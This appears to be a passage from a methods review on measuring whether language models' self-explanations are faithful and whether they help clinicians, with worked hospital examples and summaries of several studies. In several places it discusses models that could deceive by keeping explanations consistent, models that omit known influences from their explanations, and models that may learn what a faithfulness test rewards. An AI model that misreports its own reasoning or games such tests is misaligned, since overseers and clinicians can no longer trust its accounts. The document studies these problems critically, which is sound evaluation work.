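In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests which change the input don't measure faithfulness. In these tests, the evaluator edits the note, collects a new answer and explanation, and checks whether they fit together. This checks only whether the model's outputs are consistent, without comparing the explanation to the process inside the model. Different parts of the model might produce the answer and the explanation, and a model trained to deceive could keep the two consistent.

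They conclude that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Looking inside the model might not settle whether an explanation is faithful either, since it is unclear how much the computations behind the answer and the explanation could differ before the explanation stopped being faithful. When they ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results varied widely. That is good evidence that the tests don't all measure the same thing, but it doesn't show whether any of them measures faithfulness.

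Parcalabescu and Frank developed CC-SHAP to get closer to the model's processing, but they rightly still call it a measure of self-consistency. If the hospital model wrote, "The rash had nothing to do with my answer," both that sentence and the answer would depend heavily on the word "rash" in the input. CC-SHAP could therefore give a high score to a false explanation.

The best reply is that changing an input is an experiment. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. When asked why, a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If we insert "secretly" before "stayed late" and the model now answers that Jordan wants to take credit, the inserted word caused the change, whatever happened inside the model, because nothing else in the input was different.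 An explanation that still praises Jordan's generosity has left out a real cause.

This reply works for causes in the input, as long as repeated runs rule out chance. It doesn't work for the model's mechanism, so Parcalabescu and Frank are right that passing a test can't establish how the model arrived at its answer.

### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue in a July 2026 position paper that existing tests are unsuitable for language models' explanations of themselves. Besides the variation between runs and the sensitivity to commas already mentioned, they point out that edited text can make the model refuse to answer, or contain patterns that the model exploits.

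Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy. An evaluator can repeat the runs and measure how much harmless edits change the answer. Suppose removing a comma from the hospital note lowers the share of "yes" answers by 4 percentage points, while removing the sentences about the rash lowers it by 55. Sensitivity to punctuation then can't explain the larger drop. If removing the comma lowers the share by 40 points, the deletion test is unreliable for that note.

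Their objection that a model may answer from memory is harder to address. Models have continued to predict a text's sentiment after researchers removed every word that expressed sentiment. But Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation that credits the removed words. The deletion test showed in this way that the hospital model had supplied a cough from memory, so an unchanged answer is still useful if interpreted carefully.

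The paper reports no new experiments. It recommends paying more attention to whether explanations help people act, but maintains that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. On that view, evaluators still need a way to test faithfulness, even an imperfect one.

### When the test becomes a training target

If a developer trains a model to do well on a faithfulness test, a higher score could mean that the model describes its decisions better or that it has learned what the test rewards. Two recent studies trained models this way, and neither fully distinguishes between these possibilities.

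*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (December 2025) masked each word of an input in turn to find the one that most affected the model's answer, which might be "hate" in "I hate waking up early". The researchers built explanations around those words and trained two Llama 2-based models on 50,000 of them. They aptly call the explanations "pseudo-faithful". On a sample about the sentiment of social media posts, only 30% to 44% passed the test, because changing one word often left the answer the same.

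Training still helped in most settings. On that task, the share of the larger model's explanations that passed rose from 14.0% to 25.5% when the model listed the important word, and from 30.3% to 59.5% when it edited the text to reverse its answer. Training on correct answers alone produced no comparable gain. A model trained only to list important words also got better at redacting them and at editing text to reverse its answer. On new tasks, gains were smaller for listing words (7.2 and 4.4 percentage points) and unreliable for the other two formats.

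The improvement across formats is encouraging, but the researchers tested all three in the same way, by editing the input and checking whether the answer changed. A model that had learned to spot influential words would improve on all three. That is a real skill, but it is weak evidence that the model's ordinary sentences are true. The researchers left open whether the trained explanations would help anyone predict the model's answers.

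In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning. They inserted a word into a question and rewarded the explanation for mentioning the word if it had changed the answer, or for leaving it out if it hadn't. After training, the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation was 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. Half the insertions in the data changed the answer, so mentioning every inserted word, or none, would have given a correlation of zero.

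They also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to detect the influence, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552, but generally did not mention it in their explanations. Evidently, a model can have usable information about its own decision and still omit it from its explanation.

Cheah and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to a different kind of influence, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Llama, trained only on inserted words, reached a correlation of 0.178 with these opinions. Qwen showed no transfer, and training on opinions didn't help either model with inserted words. The gains did extend to new sets of questions. The paper's highest figures, 0.664 and 0.691, are harder to use because it gives the same numbers for the yes/no training and the reinforcement learning, which suggests a copying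 error.

Another problem with the labels is that the researchers recorded which insertions changed the original model's answers and didn't update these records as training changed the model. The paper describes the final evaluation in one place as using the trained model's answers, and in another as using the original model's. If it used the original model's, the trained model's explanations might have accurately described decisions it would no longer make. The explanations also became shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the insertion, so readers may have received less information even as the score improved.

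If a hospital is offered a model "trained for faithful explanations", it should find out which test the developers used and then run a different one. If the developers trained the model to mention inserted words, the hospital could add a colleague's opinion to the input, or have an observer predict the model's answers on related notes.

### A minimum check

Before relying on a faithfulness test, an evaluator can try it on one case with a planted cause. In the invented note below, only a made-up code indicates a drug reaction.

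> Admitted with chest infection. Day 1: started amoxicillin (K7). Day 2: slept badly. Day 5: went home.

The prompt adds a rule: "On this ward, K7 after a drug's name means that the patient reacted to it." The evaluator runs four versions 20 times each, with these invented results:

| Version | "Yes, the note reports a drug reaction" |
|---|---|
| Rule and code | 19 of 20 |
| Code without the rule | 1 of 20 |
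| Rule without the code | 0 of 20 |
| Rule and code, with "slept well" | 19 of 20 |

The rule and the code together produce the answer, and the bad night has no visible effect on it. If the extracted item "amoxicillin, unspecified reaction" appears and disappears in the same way, the evaluator knows the cause of both the answer for the whole input and the individual item.

The evaluator then writes a true explanation, "The code K7 marks a reaction to amoxicillin," and a deliberately false one, "The patient slept badly the day after starting amoxicillin." The false explanation sounds reasonable and the note supports every word of it, but a good test should score it lower than the true one. In a simulatability test, for example, an observer that reads the true explanation should predict "no" for the note without the code. If the observer predicts equally well with either explanation, perhaps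 because it worked out the code for itself, the test doesn't distinguish between them here. A deletion test will almost certainly pass this check because the evaluator used deletion to establish the cause, so the check is more informative for other kinds of test.

The evaluator should score the model's own explanations from the 19 "yes" runs in two ways. A program searches for "K7", and a person who can't see the program's results decides whether each explanation gives the code as the reason. Suppose the program accepts 17 and the person accepts 11. The evaluator should report both numbers and read the explanations that only one of them accepted. One might be "Amoxicillin (K7) was followed by a poor night's sleep," which mentions the code but gives the wrong reason.

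Repeated runs show only that the result is stable for this note. With 20 such notes, each with its own code and false explanation, a test that chose at random would rank the true explanation above the false one in 15 or more notes only about 2% of the time. If a test can't reach 15 when the causes are this obvious, its score for item A isn't worth reporting.

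## Measuring whether explanations help people, and reporting the results

A pharmacist who checks the hospital model's output needs to accept the correct items and reject the incorrect ones. An evaluator can find out whether the model's reasons make this easier only by comparing pharmacists who see the reasons with pharmacists who don't, because expert ratings and faithfulness tests don't measure it.

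### Setting up a user test

The evaluator randomly assigns pharmacists to two groups, so the groups differ only by chance. Both groups see the note, the extracted items and the quotations, but only one sees the reasons.

Comparing people who have the model's output with people who have none shows whether the output helps, but not whether explanations do. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a pilot in which two researchers extracted data from clinical trial papers, with a model's output for half of the tasks. Their accuracy was 0.85 with the output and 0.80 without it, and they took 83.3 seconds per task instead of 113.9.

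The sample has to include items that the model got wrong. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a randomized trial in which accuracy was 100% with and without the model, so the trial couldn't show whether people would catch the model's mistakes. Even experts can miss many mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

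Suppose 20 pharmacists see the hospital model's reasons and 20 don't. Each judges 50 items, 10 of which are wrong.

| Measure | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right items accepted | 640 of 800 (80%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| Wrong items rejected | 120 of 200 (60%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| All judgements correct | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | 830 of 1,000 (83%) |
| Average time per item | 70 seconds | 55 seconds |
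| Average confidence when mistaken (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The reasons raised the pharmacists' average accuracy by 7 points, although they caught far fewer wrong items. Their accuracy rose 15 points on right items and fell 25 points on wrong ones, so the average rises whenever more than 62.5% of the items are right. If half the items had been wrong, the same changes would have lowered average accuracy from 70% to 65%. The time saved isn't clearly a benefit either, since the pharmacists may have saved it by checking less.

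Many experiments make half the outputs wrong. *HoT* (2025), which studies highlighted facts in questions and answers, uses 30 right and 30 wrong answers from each of two datasets in its user test. This gives a good estimate for wrong answers, but people who notice that half the outputs are wrong will probably check more carefully than they would on a ward where one in ten is wrong. The evaluator should state the proportion and, if possible, run a smaller test with the proportion users would meet in practice.

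Studies should also show each output with its explanation to some people and without it to others. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, showed 23 health professionals ten invented cases of patients with cancer and COVID-19. An older kind of statistical model recommended admission or discharge for each patient. Participants saw only a score with the first five recommendations and explanatory charts with the other five. The model wrongly recommended discharging one patient in each set. Fifteen participants followed the wrong advice without the charts, and 11 followed it with them. But everyone saw the same patients in the same order, so the second wrong recommendation may have been easier to spot even without the charts.

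### An experiment with 101 radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested several explanation formats on 101 practising US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

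The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without a model and gave the others advice from a version of GPT-4 released in early 2024. Another 24 saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. They left the model's mistakes in the advice.

| Advice | Change in doctors' accuracy, in points (95% interval) | Model's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that doctors followed |
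|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for the first, 80% for any | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30.4% |

The changes are relative to the group without a model. The last column gives ranges because doctors followed wrong diagnoses at different rates depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list of five by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3).

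Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped because doctors could compare them with their own knowledge, then follow sound advice and override flawed advice. They suggest that a list of five diagnoses hindered doctors by discouraging them from considering other diagnoses.

This account fits the comparison with the list but not the comparison with the diagnosis alone. Doctors who saw the steps followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They also followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was wrong and 90.8% when it was right, which would be unlikely if they had checked the steps carefully.

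Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since the model got one more diagnosis right out of 20 when asked for step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the correctness of the advice, but no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out cases in which the advice made a larger difference. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so a format could have raised their accuracy merely by persuading them to agree with the model.

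### When explanations increase acceptance of wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered obscure yes/no or two-choice questions with a model's help. Explanations made them agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations also made them more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

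Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people who had finished high school to judge answers to very hard science and maths problems. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw an argument for the answer, while another saw arguments for and against it. Each group had 25 people.

In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to use a model's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Explanations had no significant effect on that choice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools.

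Each cell below gives the result without an explanation, then with one.

| Study and explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, supporting details | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% |
| Palod and colleagues, argument for | 60.4% → 74.0% | 45.8% → 42.0% |
| Palod and colleagues, for and against | 60.4% → 67.7% | 45.8% → 53.1% |
| Warren and colleagues, reasons for the verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 64.5% → 60.5% |
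| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, model's explanation | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

For the LSAT, the last column counts people who went on to give the correct answer, which is harder than just rejecting the model's.

The difference probably depends on whether readers can check what the explanation claims. An LSAT question contains most of what someone needs to test an argument, whereas few people can check an obscure fact from memory. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when the model's answer was wrong, people answered correctly in 30.3% of cases if its explanation contradicted itself and in 16.7% if it didn't. When the model gave a wrong answer with no explanation, links to sources also raised people's accuracy, from 21.8% to 31.8%, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one.

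Palod and colleagues draw stronger conclusions than their results support. They report that the model's written reasoning made people accept answers regardless of correctness, but people accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with the reasoning and 54.2% without any explanation. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point improvement from arguments for and against has a 95% interval of roughly −7 to 21 points, even if we treat every judgement as independent.

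An explanation can also discourage people from checking the evidence. Warren and colleagues put the evidence one click away in the same window. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations. The hospital's evaluator should record how often pharmacists open the note, since a good explanation might lead them to stop reading it.

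### Why a useful explanation need not be faithful

In the study by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments for and against them. The arguments could therefore help people judge an answer without describing how R1 had reached it. People rated V3's one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's own written reasoning. People who found R1's reasoning helpful were less accurate (55.8%) than those who didn't (66.7%), so helpfulness ratings are a poor substitute for measuring people's decisions.

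For item A, a pharmacist can likewise use "The rash appeared two days after the first dose" to find and check the dates, even if the model extracted amoxicillin because of its name. Herrewijnen and colleagues object to acting on unfaithful explanations. Their objection is therefore too strong when the reader is checking a claim about the note and has the note open, though it is right when the reader plans to rely on the explanation as a description of the model.

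Clinicians may care more about an output than about its explanation. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses and showed them conflicting explanations of the same alert. The conflict didn't worry them much as long as the alert was accurate. But every alert in the exercise was accurate, and on a ward clinicians wouldn't know in advance whether an alert was.

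### A reporting template

The sample size depends on how precise the result needs to be. For a proportion p and a margin of error m, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), three doctors checked items extracted from hospital discharge summaries. The paper assumes an accuracy of 80% and a margin of error of 6 percentage points, which requires 171 cases. A hospital that wants the same precision for wrong items alone needs 171 wrong items. If 15% of items are wrong, it would have to check about 1,140 items, and more if several come from the same note.

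The template below reports an invented evaluation of 200 randomly chosen notes. Two pharmacists rated the explanations, and other pharmacists took part in the user tests. The 95% intervals in brackets come from resampling whole notes for the item-level checks and pharmacists for the user tests.

| | Input-level explanations | Item-level explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 200 answers, 20 of them wrong | 300 items, 45 of them wrong |
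| Missed by the model | "No" for 14 of 150 notes with a reaction: 9% (6 to 15) | 65 of 320 reactions: 20% (15 to 26) |
| **Grounding** | Every stated fact is in the note: 184 of 200, 92% (87 to 95) | Quotation exists: 294 of 300, 98% (96 to 99). Quotation is sufficient: 186 of 300, 62% (55 to 69) |
| Wrong outputs | 12 of 20, 60% (39 to 78) | Quotation exists: 42 of 45, 93% (84 to 100) |
| **Expert rating** | Both accept 170 of 200, 85% (79 to 89); they disagree on 14; kappa 0.66 | Both accept 231 of 300, 77% (71 to 83); they disagree on 36; kappa 0.57 |
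| Wrong outputs | 8 of 20, 40% (22 to 61) | 16 of 45, 36% (20 to 52) |
| **Faithfulness test** | An observer predicts 160 of 200 answers on related notes without the explanation and 172 with it: +6 points (1 to 11) | Deleting the quotation lowers extraction by 42 points more than the control does (31 to 53); 40 items, 20 runs per version |
| Wrong outputs | 10 of 20 without, 9 with: −5 points (−27 to 17) | Only 6 items tested, too few for an estimate |
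| **Effect on users** (20 per group) | Right answers accepted: 88% without, 93% with: +5 points (−1 to 11) | Right items accepted: 80% without, 95% with: +15 points (8 to 22) |
| Wrong outputs | Rejected: 45% without, 50% with: +5 points (−9 to 19) | Rejected: 60% without, 35% with: −25 points (−38 to −12) |
| Missed reactions that users found | Not measured | 38% without, 29% with: −9 points (−21 to 3) |

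The quotation appears in the note for 93% of the wrong items, so checking that it appears does little to separate right items from wrong ones. The row for wrong items omits sufficiency because no quotation can be sufficient evidence for an item that the note doesn't support.

The last row is there because a neat list with good reasons might discourage pharmacists from looking for anything else. *CARE* (2026) measures something similar for summaries. Three clinicians marked important sentences that a summary had left out, and all three found more of them with automatic warnings than without. People rather than models should check for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model judge of clinical text responded about half as strongly to deletions as to altered content.

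A hospital with these results could claim that 98% of its item-level quotations are genuine, but not that 98% of its explanations are faithful or that the reasons make checking safer.

### What to show before using an explanation

| Use | Evidence needed | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying an item | The quotation is genuine and sufficient, and users catch wrong items at least as well with the explanation | Higher average accuracy, or a high helpfulness rating |
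| Finding faults in the model | Changing the stated cause changes the output, including when the output is wrong | Expert approval |
| Telling an affected person why | The stated cause made a difference to that person's case, and the person understands the explanation | A good average score on a faithfulness test |

For verification, the hospital should decide before the test how large a drop in detection of wrong outputs it would accept. If the limit is 5 points, the item-level reasons clearly fail. The input-level explanations don't pass either, because their interval includes a drop of 9 points. The hospital could show pharmacists the quotations without the reasons, or test reasons that include the evidence against each item.

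Item B's reason could be very useful to an engineer looking for faults, because the deletion tests suggested that the model really was adding known side effects. The engineer could change the prompt to forbid this and count invented coughs on new notes. If the number doesn't fall, either the diagnosis was wrong or the prompt change didn't work. The template's deletion test includes too few wrong items to support this use more generally.

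Suppose a patient asks why their record now lists a reaction to amoxicillin. The hospital has to rerun the model on this patient's note with the rash removed, because an average drop of 42 points over 40 other items doesn't explain this entry. If the explanation mentions timing, the hospital has to run the note again with the rash placed before the first dose. It also has to describe what people did, because a pharmacist may have approved the entry after reading the note.

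If the hospital can't run those tests, it can still tell the patient, "Your note records a rash two days after you started amoxicillin, and a pharmacist agreed that this was probably a reaction." The patient can then dispute the date or the pharmacist's judgement. But it shouldn't add that the model listed the reaction because of the timing.
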